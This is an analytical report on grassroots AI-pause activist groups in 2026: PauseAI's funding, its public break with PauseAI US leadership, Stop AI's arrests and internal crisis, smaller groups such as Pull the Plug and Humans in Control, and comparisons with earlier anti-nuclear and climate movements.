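PauseAI Global's leaders have listed what they consider the strongest objections to their work: that public opinion has little influence on AI policy, that nobody can build a strong enough movement in time, that the movement might turn into a general revolt against technology, and that a pause is impossible. Their best evidence on the first point is a conversation in Brussels with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. This suggests that one politician felt she needed that support, though politicians can also say this to avoid committing to anything.

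They also accept that their appeals could take money from better projects, and say they try to attract donors who wouldn't otherwise give to AI safety. In mid-2026, however, they were mostly appealing on forums full of people who already gave to it. PauseAI may also have put off some of those readers by sharing a name with PauseAI US.

One funder's refusal can also lead others to refuse. A commenter on the 2024 appeal pointed out that if an informed funder says no, others may take it as a warning. The effect is greater because there are so few large funders.

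### Where the new money is going

Much more money may be coming. According to Stan, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic had gone public by 26 November, when Chen (2026) published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of notes for funders.

Chen suspects that AI safety's big donors already have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks how likely AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. The pause in training new systems that PauseAI wants could cause such a fall. PauseAI would therefore be an odd recipient of these donors' money, since donations would be most plentiful while AI companies kept growing and might stop if the campaign succeeded.

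Some of the available money has gone to elections instead. Curi (2026) reported on the spending in October 2026 in *AI safety money floods into political races*. That same week, Hashim and Irwin (2026) described AI safety's political committees as a major funding force in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Because an election has a date and a winner, donors find out within months whether their money helped, which they can't do with the same certainty when they fund a local group in Leeds.

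### Is money the limit?

PauseAI's leaders say that the federation has enough willing people but lacks money. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources, they could build a large, effective movement in under two years.

A lack of money hasn't always been what limited PauseAI. In about 2024, it had €90,000 in the bank and more volunteers than jobs to give them, but it had to hire an organizing director before it could turn the money and volunteers into a working program.

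The position had changed by 2026, as the British chapter's figures show. Miller counted about 20 regulars in the discussion of *One Year of PauseAI UK*. At three hours a month each, they contribute about 720 hours a year, less than half of what one full-time employee works. Hiring one more person would therefore add more working time than doubling the number of regular volunteers, and that person could also train others.

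The German chapter, however, has reached politicians with almost no money by relying on full-time volunteers. So the scarce resource is probably full-time organizers, paid or unpaid. A salary is the most dependable way to get one, because few people can live on savings for long.

More funding doesn't directly produce larger crowds either. The British chapter's largest crowd, about a thousand people, came because of the news, five months after the chapter's central funding was due to end. Miller forecast only about a 50% chance that the chapter would reach 10,000 dedicated volunteers, even with ten staff. A team of that size would cost about £500,000 a year if costs rise in line with staff numbers.

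Gates also says that organizations short of money get used to thinking small and let opportunities pass. That effect is hard to measure, but lack of money clearly affected one of the British chapter's decisions. Although Miller would rather publish every donation, he accepted anonymous ones because, as he put it, "beggars can't be choosers," and the chapter needed to hire people.

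## Why PauseAI US is a separate organization

PauseAI US raises its own money and chooses its own leaders, campaigns and tone. Unlike the British chapter, it doesn't need PauseAI Global's permission to call itself PauseAI. But for more than two years the two organizations looked like parts of one movement, and many people who wanted to join or donate couldn't tell them apart. In September 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its support for the leadership of PauseAI US.

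### A national office and its volunteers

Holly Elmore's *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post from around the end of 2025, lists PauseAI US's staff as three people and its projected budget for the year as $440,000. Elmore hoped to raise $1 million for 2026, partly to hire more people. The post was also an angry farewell to effective altruism, the movement in which she had organized for a decade.

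PauseAI US has three employees, too few to organize the whole country, so it looks for volunteers to lead groups in individual cities. In a 2025 advertisement, *Volunteer Opportunity*, it asked for 5 to 15 hours a week. A local leader recruits other volunteers, collects petition signatures, meets elected officials, gets to know local journalists and activists, and runs the group's social media. Twenty leaders would give 100 to 300 hours a week, the equivalent of roughly three to seven full-time jobs.

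Applicants fill in a form, and the office looks for organizing experience and agreement with the group's mission. New volunteers then go through onboarding, apparently before they can hold any official role. PauseAI US also plans its work outside PauseAI's open Discord server.

The national office closely controls the message. Local leaders must report to it regularly and fit their work to its campaigns. Early on, when Elmore was handling the media alone, she had to correct the description of a protest and learned how much trouble a mistake could cause. She resolved in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that her first employee would check all communications, because volunteer proofreaders could miss errors of substance.

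PauseAI US is therefore more centralized than PauseAI. A group leader in Leeds belongs to a British chapter that governs itself, whereas leaders in Columbus and Seattle answer to the same small office. This suits a group that wants to influence one national legislature. Local organizers gave talks at its Washington PauseCon in April 2026, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an enthusiastic account by an attendee. Participants also protested in front of the Capitol and met congressional staff, the account says. The office can arrange the meetings, but it needs volunteers from all over the country because members of Congress care most about their own voters.

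### Six local groups or twenty

Published counts of PauseAI US's local groups range from six to 20. In its 2025 advertisement, PauseAI US said it had local groups in nine cities "and counting." By March 2026, *Local Group Leader*, an entry on an effective altruism opportunities board, described it as active in 20 cities. An AI system wrote that entry, and being active in a city could mean less than having a group there. The lowest figure, six local groups, comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that doesn't explain how it got the number.

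Recruitment may account for much of the difference. In April 2026 PauseAI US was advertising on the volunteering site Points of Light for local leaders in 17 cities, and for a leader each in Texas and Michigan. Some of those cities may already have had a group that wanted a second leader, while others may have had no group yet. The list included San Francisco, where PauseAI US is registered as a volunteer employer.

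The twenty cities are probably places where PauseAI US had volunteers or was looking for them. The count of nine groups is the most trustworthy because it comes from the organization itself, but it is also the oldest. In spring 2026, the number of groups that met regularly was probably closer to nine than to twenty. It could have risen since, because the alarm in September brought newcomers to groups like these everywhere.

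### How they came to share a name

People used the PauseAI name before either organization legally existed. In 2023 Elmore organized American protests against Meta's open release of its AI models and ahead of the British AI summit. The two organizations registered separately in early 2024. By May of that year, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* introduced her as running the movement's "US front."

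The separation didn't seem to bother anyone at the time. As late as 2025, PauseAI described itself as an international body whose national groups typically had their own legal entities, as PauseAI US did. PauseAI's volunteer software lead wrote that the two organizations shared many members and worked closely together, but that PauseAI US had better connections in Washington and held more of its protests at AI companies. PauseAI lists a February 2024 protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters among its own milestones.

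Outsiders were understandably confused about whether PauseAI US was part of PauseAI. In late 2025, Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* called it one of PauseAI's most prominent local groups. Goldman correctly described it as separate a few months later. But PauseAI's own *National groups* page still included the United States in March 2026, the month PauseAI adopted its new charter.

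That charter came 26 months after PauseAI US registered. The licence binds only groups that accept it, and PauseAI US was outside the federation, so PauseAI Global had no licence to revoke. It could have tried to claim the name in an American court, but PauseAI US had been using it openly for two years while PauseAI listed Elmore on its website. A lawsuit would also have cost money that PauseAI Global didn't have.

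Elmore has had the same problem with Stop AI, whose founders she expelled from PauseAI. A commenter on her fundraising post blamed PauseAI for a protest in which activists interrupted a talk and called the speaker a murderer, but then learned that Stop AI was responsible. Elmore replied that Stop AI's founders had treated her group badly by "basically stealing our name."

### PauseAI withdraws its endorsement

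After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the violence and described the community it wanted its supporters to be, one that is open, welcoming and acts in good faith.

Elmore thinks politeness is part of the problem. She believes it is wrong to work for the leading AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in what they are doing. "This is not something we can be nice about and discuss over tea," she wrote on X in mid-2026. She also wrote that her posts represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to express, which made them hard to treat as private opinions.

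That summer, Matilda da Rui and Fournes published *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a long essay asking donors to support PauseAI. The essay mentioned PauseAI US only to say that it was a distinct entity with different leaders and a different approach. David Kasten, who also works on AI safety, objected in the comments that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing about the American group, and that the essay should have explained at the beginning how closely the two were linked. Da Rui answered that this history wasn't central to the essay, and promised that PauseAI would say more about it.

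PauseAI withdrew its endorsement on or shortly before 4 September 2026, judging by a participant in the argument that followed who used that date to mean "until now." In an email to supporters, Fournes announced that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership." To explain the decision, he wrote that PauseAI was happy to point out harmful actions, "but we condemn attacks on people's character." He said such attacks conflicted with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence and that the movement wouldn't win by vilifying people it needed to persuade. He added that he looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

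Elmore had answered this kind of criticism well before the break. In her fundraising post, she complained that effective altruists treated "justified, straightforward disapproval" as bad manners and made their support conditional on kindness. She argued that people should join because they think a pause would help the world, "not bc I was nice to them." On her account, researchers who join an AI company to change it from within soon find reasons to go along with it. Polite criticism makes this easier because they can ignore it, but an angry confrontation might start them thinking.

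One of Elmore's employees defended her in the comments on PauseAI's essay. He agreed that it is wrong to work for these companies, including in sales and design, because all of those workers could find other jobs. He also denied that Elmore's posts mattered more to the organization than its lobbying.

### Whom the confrontations put off, and whom they attracted

Kasten had a personal reason to object. By his account, Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He refused to donate to PauseAI US while she was associated with it, or to PauseAI Global as long as it kept the same name and didn't describe the two groups' early ties accurately. Even so, he had told other people that PauseAI US would be a good choice if it matched their values.

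Not everyone who looked into the dispute took Kasten's side. One reader found the post that had provoked Elmore, which Kasten described as a joke, and thought her reading of it was the most natural one. Another potential donor, Caleb Biddulph, read Elmore's posts for a while and liked many of them. He was looking for a group that wouldn't soon have plenty of money from Anthropic's newly rich employees, and PauseAI US seemed unusually unlikely to get it.

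Volunteers' accounts show the same disagreement. After PauseAI's announcement, one person said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because PauseAI seemed to approve of Elmore's hostility. Another had disliked PauseAI for about a year before realizing that the American group was the reason. But a reader of Elmore's fundraising post thought her anger was effective at attracting people who were tired of effective altruism's caution, because it showed them that others felt the same way.

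A reply to that post shows how the approach could go wrong. A commenter called Tristan told Elmore that she was pushing away undecided people, and she accused him of threatening not to care about a problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone else then pointed out that Tristan had worked with Elmore's organizing director on a project promoting grassroots visits to Congress, and was the sort of person she might want to hire.

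None of this measures the overall effect, because nearly all of these people spend time on forums about AI safety or effective altruism, where many readers know someone at an AI company. The forum's votes give a slightly broader picture. One of Elmore's harshest posts there, which accused readers of selling out, ended with a net score of three after 60 votes, so many readers must have voted for it. It is not known how people outside these forums, such as nurses or truck drivers, would have reacted.

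Funders' reactions may matter more, because there are so few funders. According to one participant in the September discussion, the Survival and Flourishing Fund stopped paying for advocacy altogether and refused anything that resembled a call for violence, under a definition broad enough to include some jokes. This person believed that PauseAI Global had lost its chance of a grant as a result, and that anger at PauseAI US was a substantial part of the reason. If that is right, PauseAI Global lost its chance partly because of posts that it hadn't written and couldn't take down.

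### The argument about judging character

Many people who disliked Elmore's posts still thought PauseAI had given a bad reason for the break. They objected most to PauseAI treating an attack on someone's character as a breach of nonviolence. One of them argued that people need to judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, and that what someone has done is among the best evidence of it. On this view, people should answer an unfair accusation by showing that it is false, and a ban on all such accusations would protect people who deserve them.

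Liron Shapira, host of the online show Doom Debates, explained the reasoning behind many of Elmore's judgments: if advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, then helping to build it is wrong, and a person who does so is behaving as a bad person would. Another commenter objected that the last step depends on whether that person knows the work is dangerous. Most people at AI companies who worry about extinction think they are reducing the risk. They may be deceiving themselves, but an outsider can't easily tell. Shapira also thought that Elmore sometimes condemned people without giving enough of her reasoning to convince a neutral reader.

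PauseAI's rule also had defenders. One compared it to the advice of marriage counselors, who find that couples can usually discuss what one partner did but seldom recover once one insists that the other is a bad person. Another suspected that PauseAI really objected to Elmore's conduct as a whole, but stated an overly broad principle because describing that conduct in detail would have looked petty.

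The most useful suggestion was that organizations and individuals should follow different rules. PauseAI can safely say in public that a company made a promise and later dropped it, because it can verify both facts. It can't verify why the chief executive dropped the promise, and its members may disagree about the reason, so it should leave them to decide individually whether to call the executive a liar. This distinction would have given PauseAI a stronger case than nonviolence did, and the rule for organizations would still have covered Elmore, since she had said that her posts spoke for PauseAI US.

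Elmore's support for "Nuremberg" trials of AI developers caused a separate argument. Some readers associated the name with punishing people, perhaps by death, under laws written after the event. They feared that safety researchers inside the companies would stop sharing evidence with campaigners who hoped to prosecute them. Oliver Habryka, who supported such trials, replied that fair trials are society's alternative to violence, and that he wanted courts to apply existing laws. Even if Habryka is right about trials, it's hard to persuade people to change sides while telling them they will be put on trial if they lose.

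### One moderate group and one confrontational group

Some people thought the movement could use both approaches. A confrontational group makes strong demands familiar, so a moderate group seems reasonable by comparison and can negotiate. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect. Elmore told donors in 2024 that a blunt demand can also make milder proposals seem reasonable, and PauseAI US expects most of the good it does to come from this, even if no treaty follows.

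Shapira said he had felt the effect himself. He already publicly judged people in the AI industry, and seeing Elmore go further made it easier for him to do more of it. A skeptic answered that harsh moral condemnation hadn't achieved much in animal advocacy, where Elmore used to work. Neither offered more than personal impressions.

PauseAI's leaders accept that a movement needs different kinds of groups. In their essay, da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American activist who argued that lasting movements have four roles to fill. Citizens make a concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the public to notice the issue from outside those institutions, and change agents organize the public. PauseAI wants to be the change agent. Its leaders warn that it would lose credibility if people took it for a rebel.

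This is a good argument for giving the two groups different names. If a moderate negotiator and an angry protester both introduce themselves as PauseAI, a politician has no reason to find one of them reassuring. One commenter on the break proposed a solution that a donor could fund. Elmore would hand over the name, start a new organization with a fiercer one, and agree to be slightly more careful about whom she criticized. Both groups could then keep doing what they are good at. But she would have to give up a name she has spent years building, at the request of people who had just disowned her.

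### What the break means for American volunteers

The volunteer who posted Fournes's email for discussion called the situation "really confusing" and asked what supporters in the United States should do now. Some supporters had been confused for much longer, like the American who had applied to PauseAI US by mistake. On PauseAI's own Discord server, a newcomer (equal-aqua, in *Lack of local communities*) asked how to help without a local group, and someone replied that anyone in the United States should join the PauseAI US server because "that's where we coordinate." An American who follows that advice today will join an organization whose leaders PauseAI no longer supports.

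The timing made this worse, because the September rush of new supporters began within two weeks of the announcement. Americans looking for PauseAI in those weeks could easily have found either organization, and few would have known that the two had just fallen out.

PauseAI Global could end the confusion by changing its name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, wrote that in PauseAI Global's position he would be "frantic" to cut ties with PauseAI US and would probably rename the organization to do it. Others thought this would reward PauseAI US by leaving it as the only group with the name. A new name would also make recruiting harder for the British chapter, which relies on its well-known name to bring in newcomers. That chapter was still calling itself PauseAI UK in late November.

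The other possibility is to start a new American chapter, which Fournes's message to US supporters left open. The chapter would need a name that couldn't be confused with PauseAI US and a team willing to compete with an established group for volunteers and donors. PauseAI could offer that team little money and couldn't pay its usual stipends.

PauseAI has a strong reason to try anyway, because most of the leading AI companies are American. One potential donor had held back from giving to PauseAI mainly because it didn't operate in the United States or China. The donor guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Volunteers in Australia replied that their government has some influence with both the United States and China, and that they can't realistically lobby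 Congress themselves.

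## Stop AI and other small protest groups

Holly Elmore harshly criticizes people who work at AI companies, but her group, PauseAI, doesn't break the law to stop them. Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, were willing to break the law, and Elmore says she expelled them from PauseAI for that reason. Goldman reports only her account, so the two men may already have been leaving.

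Reichstadter had protested this way before. In 2022, during protests in Washington over the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, he chained himself to a security fence and climbed to the top of a bridge. He was in his forties during Stop AI's protests, and Kirchner was in his twenties. A July press release (Stop AI, 2025) lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen, whom Goldman doesn't mention.

In its written proposal, Stop AI calls on governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI smarter than humans. PauseAI asks only for a pause, so the two groups disagree about the goal as well as the methods.

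### How many people belong to Stop AI

Stop AI doesn't appear to have published a membership figure or any accounts. Its July 2025 press release announced a two-hour protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on a Friday afternoon. The release suggests a very small operation, since it gave a Gmail address as the group's general contact and the three co-founders' own phone numbers for journalists.

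Valerie Sizemore, one of the five co-leaders in April 2026, told Goldman that the group was still focusing on protests at AI companies' San Francisco headquarters. The group doesn't seem to have explained how the five make decisions, or whether members choose them. With five leaders and a focus on one city, it probably has a few dozen active people at most, but that is a guess.

Attendance at other protests in San Francisco makes the guess more plausible. Sizemore said Stop AI had joined a local protest in March by Stop the AI Race, a separate campaign that asks the heads of AI companies to commit publicly to pausing if their rivals do too. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) reported that dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic and then went on to OpenAI and xAI. Only some of them can have come from Stop AI.

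Michael Trazzi, the campaign's organizer, announced another protest in *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes* and cited the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants come from AI safety circles and half from groups such as those fighting data centers. If 80 people had come in March and the split had been the same, about 40 would have come from AI safety circles. Stop AI would have shared those 40 with every other such group in the area.

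On 17 September 2026, the day after the Downing Street protest in London, Stop the AI Race held a rally in San Francisco outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Despite the alarm about AI that month, only about two dozen people came, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, and Trazzi had called for a "rapid-response" march that same week. A Saturday march with two months' notice would have been a fairer test of how many people the campaign could bring.

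Activists announced a more ambitious march for Saturday 14 November, in six cities. Nobody appears to have published attendance figures, either in total or for any one city. Without such figures, the announcement shows what the organizers hoped for but is little evidence of their strength.

### Arrests, a subpoena and the loss of both founders

Stop AI is best known for blockading OpenAI's offices. Police arrested some members, and the cases led to a criminal trial. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

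In November 2025 the court case gave the group its biggest moment of publicity. A member of Stop AI's defense team handed a subpoena, a legal order to appear in court, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Newspapers across the country covered it.

The same month, the group nearly broke up. Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another leader, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people," and the company told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about the group in April 2026, so no court had heard his side.

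In early December, officers booked Reichstadter into the San Francisco County Jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. The judge had issued the order after an earlier arrest.

Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025, which must have been after 24 July, when they were still its press contacts. Goldman doesn't say why Reichstadter was removed or whether he still belonged to the group when he went to jail. Nothing in Goldman's account connects Reichstadter with the alleged assault or the threats, so the two removals may have had little in common.

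Losing two founders within a few months could easily have ended a group as small as Stop AI, and Goldman writes that its momentum "unraveled." By March 2026 it was protesting in the street again, with five people sharing the leadership. This arrangement is safer than the old one because if one leader leaves, four others still know the journalists, lawyers and members. In July 2025, a reporter calling Stop AI could speak to one of three founders, two of whom had left by the new year.

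### What the risk of arrest costs a group

Most people can't risk being arrested, even for a cause they believe in. A nurse or teacher may have to explain a criminal record to an employer, an engineer on a work visa may worry about losing the right to stay in the country, and a parent held overnight by the police needs someone to collect the children. In advertising its February 2026 march in London, PauseAI promised that the event would be legal and arranged with the police, to make it as inclusive and family-friendly as possible.

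The people who can risk a conviction are often at an unusual point in their lives. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* describes Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Someone with a long career behind them has less to fear from a conviction than a student about to apply for a first job, and may also be more convincing to a jury or a journalist. But there are few such people, and a group that depends on them will grow slowly.

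A group like Stop AI can still use people who want to stay out of jail. Someone has to film the blockade, talk to reporters and wait outside the police station. Stop AI's July 2025 protest was an ordinary picket that anyone could join. But newcomers have to trust the group to keep pickets separate from blockades, and they may not want their names on its list at all.

Arrests also wear down the group's most committed members. After a first arrest, a judge can order the protester to keep away from the building, as happened to Reichstadter. A protester who returns then risks jail for standing on a pavement where anyone else can stand. This is a serious loss for a group that mainly protests at a few company headquarters, because repeated arrests leave fewer experienced people able to go to the next protest.

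Stop AI hasn't made the legal costs of its court cases public. They may be modest, because California provides free lawyers to defendants who can't afford one, but the defendants' time is harder to replace. If four members stood trial for ten eight-hour days, they would spend 320 hours in court, not counting meetings with lawyers. PauseAI UK's 20 regular volunteers, at three hours a month each, would need more than five months to put in that much time.

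Supporters of civil disobedience can argue that a trial is part of the campaign because it puts the group's argument before a jury and the newspapers. The subpoena gives them some support, since it let a handful of activists demand testimony from Altman, one of the most powerful people in the industry. But the court sets the schedule, and the group can't choose to postpone a trial when two founders have just left. Goldman's article, published five months after the subpoena, doesn't mention a verdict or any testimony from Altman.

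The risk of arrest probably keeps Stop AI smaller than it would otherwise be, though nobody has measured by how much. It isn't the only reason the group is small, since Stop AI also works in one city, asks for a permanent ban, and has had a very public crisis. Lawful protests in San Francisco haven't drawn big crowds either, and the one outside Dreamforce drew two dozen people. PauseAI US, which obeys the law and has paid staff, had only about nine local groups by its own count in 2025.

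In their 2025 overview of groups that newcomers could join, Ben and Severin called Stop AI "the spicy end of this spectrum" and suggested watching its YouTube channel to learn about its protests. The group may have trouble turning viewers into protesters, because many people will watch a blockade online, and a few may admire it, without ever thinking of going to one.

### Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence

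Stop AI describes itself in its proposal as a nonviolent civil resistance organization. The suspect in the April 2026 attack on Altman's home had briefly used the group's public forum. After the attack, Stop AI said it had "always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that its present leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence in both word and action.

The word "always" is awkward, given the allegation that one of the group's founders hit a fellow leader. But the group was talking about its activism, and nobody has accused it of planning violence at a protest. It also says it removed Kirchner, as a group committed to nonviolence should, although it can't prevent a former member from acting alone.

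Sizemore told Goldman that some members were anxious about being linked with the attack. While others wanted the protests to stop, she thought nonviolent organizing mattered more than ever because it gives people "something other than violence to do." Mauro Lubrano, the extremism researcher at the University of Bath, offers some support for this view. He points out that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. He advises engaging with groups like these, since ignoring them can feed resentment.

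Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who follows the movement, sees the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025 as a warning that people should have heeded. Kirchner's case doesn't settle which of them is right. As a leader of the group, he had plenty of nonviolent work to do and allegedly gave up on it anyway. But one man in a crisis is weak evidence of how protest groups affect the thousands of other people who take part in them.

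The case shows how vulnerable a tiny group is to one person's behavior. If a local organizer in Lyon had made such threats, PauseAI could have cut ties and continued working in more than a dozen countries. Stop AI operated in only one city, and the man involved was one of its founders.

### Pull the Plug in Britain

Pull the Plug, which shared the February 2026 march with PauseAI and led the 5 December march, is mainly concerned with AI's current effects on jobs, public services and the environment. Its *About Us* says it is not against technology or AI. The group wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then decide what should happen, and to carry out their decisions.

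The page lists a team of five, by first name, who handle the website and its content, media, fundraising and campaigns. It doesn't show which of them are paid or how much money the group raises. The team's fundraiser seeks money from members, foundations and individual donors, a wider mix than PauseAI UK had when PauseAI Global still covered its costs.

A group of five can't fill a street in central London alone, so Pull the Plug draws on organizations that already have members. The form in its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists blocs that marchers can join, including climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. A trade unionist can march behind a familiar banner without joining a new group. Pull the Plug also helped people book buses to the march at whatever price they could pay, according to its *Let People Control AI*, and its London local group met three days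 beforehand to make placards, with free food provided.

This lets a small team gather a large crowd efficiently, but it makes the team dependent on its partners. If the climate groups lost interest in AI, the next march could be much smaller even if Pull the Plug itself stayed the same size.

On the sign-up form, people can also tick "action taking" or offer to help with art, film, fundraising or technical work. Nothing on the form indicates whether any of the actions carry a risk of arrest. Still, volunteers who would rather paint banners than sit down in a road can say so at the start, so organizers don't have to find out later.

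### Humans in Control in the United States

Humans in Control, an American group with paid staff, started later than the others. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026 and later helped compile the November survey of grassroots groups. In the survey, Gates calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. That may be correct, but it is the view of the founder of one of the groups, as the survey discloses.

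Humans in Control wants to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential election. It is building teams in states likely to vote early in the primaries, where candidates spend months meeting small audiences and a dozen well-prepared volunteers can get noticed. Its eventual goal is an international agreement not to develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it, which is close to what PauseAI Germany asks for. But Humans in Control talks to voters just as much about jobs, scams and children's safety.

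The organization uses what American campaigners call a snowflake model. Employees recruit and train volunteer leaders, and each leader recruits and runs a team. The model resembles PauseAI's idea of organizers who train organizers, except that its central staff are paid from the start. The organization pairs a charity with a second legal body, much as PauseAI US planned to do. The charity trains volunteers and educates the public, while the second body can approach election candidates. Only gifts to the charity are tax-deductible.

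It also accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. This rule makes it hard for a company's leaders to buy influence openly. It does less to stop employees' gifts from depending on their companies' share prices.

Its change of leader was very different from Stop AI's. On 10 August 2026, after about seven months, Gates handed over to Jon Warnow, who had co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organize the People's Climate March. Gates said the job now needed someone with more experience of running a grassroots organization, and stayed on to help. Founders don't usually reach that conclusion so early. Warnow had already worked closely with the team, so the volunteers knew him.

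A grant application from Humans in Control gives a better idea of what this kind of organizing costs. The group asked for between $25,000 and $75,000 to start chapters on college campuses, beginning with the University of Virginia. The smaller sum would pay for at least four chapters, at no more than about $6,250 each. Only $10,000 of it would go directly to the chapters, which would usually get about $2,000 each to start. The rest would pay for training, travel, materials and administration. Student leaders would be unpaid, and existing full-time staff would supervise them at no charge to the grant, so the full cost of a chapter is higher than the amount requested for it.

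The table compares the four groups as they stood in 2026.

| Group | Who runs it | Money | Latest crowd reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | Five co-leaders | No published accounts | No separate count |
| Stop the AI Race | A coalition; Michael Trazzi organizes | Not stated | About two dozen, 17 September |
| Pull the Plug | A team of five | Members, foundations and individuals; amounts not stated | Hundreds, 5 December, with Extinction Rebellion |
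| Humans in Control | Executive director and paid organizers | Donations to two legal bodies; sought $25,000 to $75,000 for students | No count published |

Humans in Control planned its own national day of action, called "AI Reality Check," for Saturday 14 November, the same day as the six-city march. Volunteers in towns and cities across the country were to give a presentation on the risks of AI. Any estimate of how many Americans turned out that day will have to count people who attended a talk separately from people who marched.

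The organization says that people have been willing to take part, but that it is too early to tell whether they will stay, take on real responsibility and keep their teams going without much help from staff. It also worries that in-person organizing may grow too slowly to matter by 2028, and is building remote programs in case it does. It has said that if a campus's student chapter produces few trained leaders, few returning volunteers or little activity, the money may go to another campus or a different kind of student work.

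## How large environmental and peace groups were at the same age

Some earlier groups grew very quickly, although Humans in Control raises the concern that face-to-face organizing may grow too slowly to matter by 2028. SANE, an American group that campaigned against nuclear weapons tests, had about 25,000 members in the summer of 1958, only a year after its founders first met. PauseAI reported "over 600 members" when it was about two years old.

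SANE is a harsh comparison for PauseAI, because people remember SANE partly for how fast it grew. A fairer comparison needs several groups when they were about PauseAI's age, including some that failed.

PauseAI turned three and a half in November 2026. SANE reached that age in December 1960, and the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in August 1961. Two recent climate groups, the Sunrise Movement in the United States and Extinction Rebellion in Britain, reached it in October 2020 and April 2022 respectively. Groups rarely have counts from exactly that age, so the table mostly uses figures from their first four years.

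The meaning of "member" is harder to establish than the dates. The Independent reported that Friends of the Earth had 226,300 supporters in Britain in 1990, while British government statistics gave it 111,000 members in 1991. The larger figure probably includes people who gave money without joining, since it is unlikely that half the supporters left within a year.

A dash in the table means that there is no sound figure for those years.

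| Group and starting year | Members or supporters | Local groups | Paid staff | Money | Largest protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANE, 1957 | About 25,000 members, 1958; "member" not defined | 130, 1958 | A "tiny" national office | – | 20,000, New York, 1960 |
| CND, 1958 | No national membership until 1966 | 760, spring 1960 | Seven regional full-timers, 1960 | Budget of £30,000, 1961 | About 150,000, London, 1961 |
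| Friends of the Earth, Britain, 1970 or 1971 | About 1,000 members, 1971 | More than 70, 1973 | – | – | – |
| Greenpeace, Vancouver, 1970 | – | – | – | $17,164 from a concert, 1970 | – |
| Greenpeace, Britain, 1977 | About 30,000 supporters, 1981 | – | – | – | – |
| Sunrise Movement, 2017 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Extinction Rebellion, 2018 | No formal membership | – | – | – | Thousands, London, 2018 |
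| Direct Action Committee, 1957 | A core of about 35, 1961 | – | – | Debt of £650, 1961 | 2,000, Holy Loch, 1961 |
| Student Peace Union, 1959 | 1,500 members, 1961 | – | – | – | – |
| PauseAI UK, 2023 | About 20 regular volunteers and 100 occasional ones, June 2026 | Several starting, June 2026 | Two, 2026 | Costs of £100,000 a year, 2026 | About 1,000, London, 2026 |

### SANE's famous founders

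SANE's founders were already well known. According to History News Network's *An Anniversary to Celebrate If You Oppose War*, 27 prominent Americans met in New York in June 1957. Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett, a former secretary of the Quaker American Friends Service Committee, had invited them. That November they published an advertisement in the *New York Times* signed by 48 famous people. Thousands of readers wrote to SANE's small office, held meetings or paid to reprint the advertisement elsewhere.

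Penn Libraries' *SANE, Inc. Greater Philadelphia Council (Pa.) Records*, a guide to the papers of one branch, describes the local groups as forming spontaneously to buy newspaper space. SANE encouraged such groups in a full-page 1958 advertisement, covered in Time's *THE ATOM*, that told readers to write to the president and Congress and to "organize a group" in their community. Because SANE had already written the text, a new group could start at once by raising some money and calling the local newspaper.

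SANE also had good timing. The NYC Nuclear Archive lists three events in 1957 that made Americans worry about nuclear tests: a speech by the humanitarian Albert Schweitzer, congressional hearings on radioactive fallout and a petition from 2,000 scientists. Campaigners in the late 1940s had been less lucky. Government scientists feared being called communists, and the United World Federalists, who wanted a world government, struggled with money and McCarthyism.

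An EBSCO reference article also gives SANE 25,000 members and "more than one hundred chapters," but both accounts may rest on SANE's own claim. Neither explains whether members had to pay or only sign something. Even if half of them had only returned a coupon, SANE would still have had far more members at one year old than PauseAI reported at two.

SANE already had those members when it held its first demonstrations in 1959, according to Penn Libraries, whereas PauseAI protested in the street from the start. SANE's supporters were mainly intellectuals, with some business people, according to civilresistance.info's *Milton Katz*, a note on a history of the group. Students tended to prefer more radical organizations. SANE filled Madison Square Garden for a rally in May 1960. Eleanor Roosevelt spoke there, according to Peace Action, SANE's successor.

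### How CND took over an existing movement

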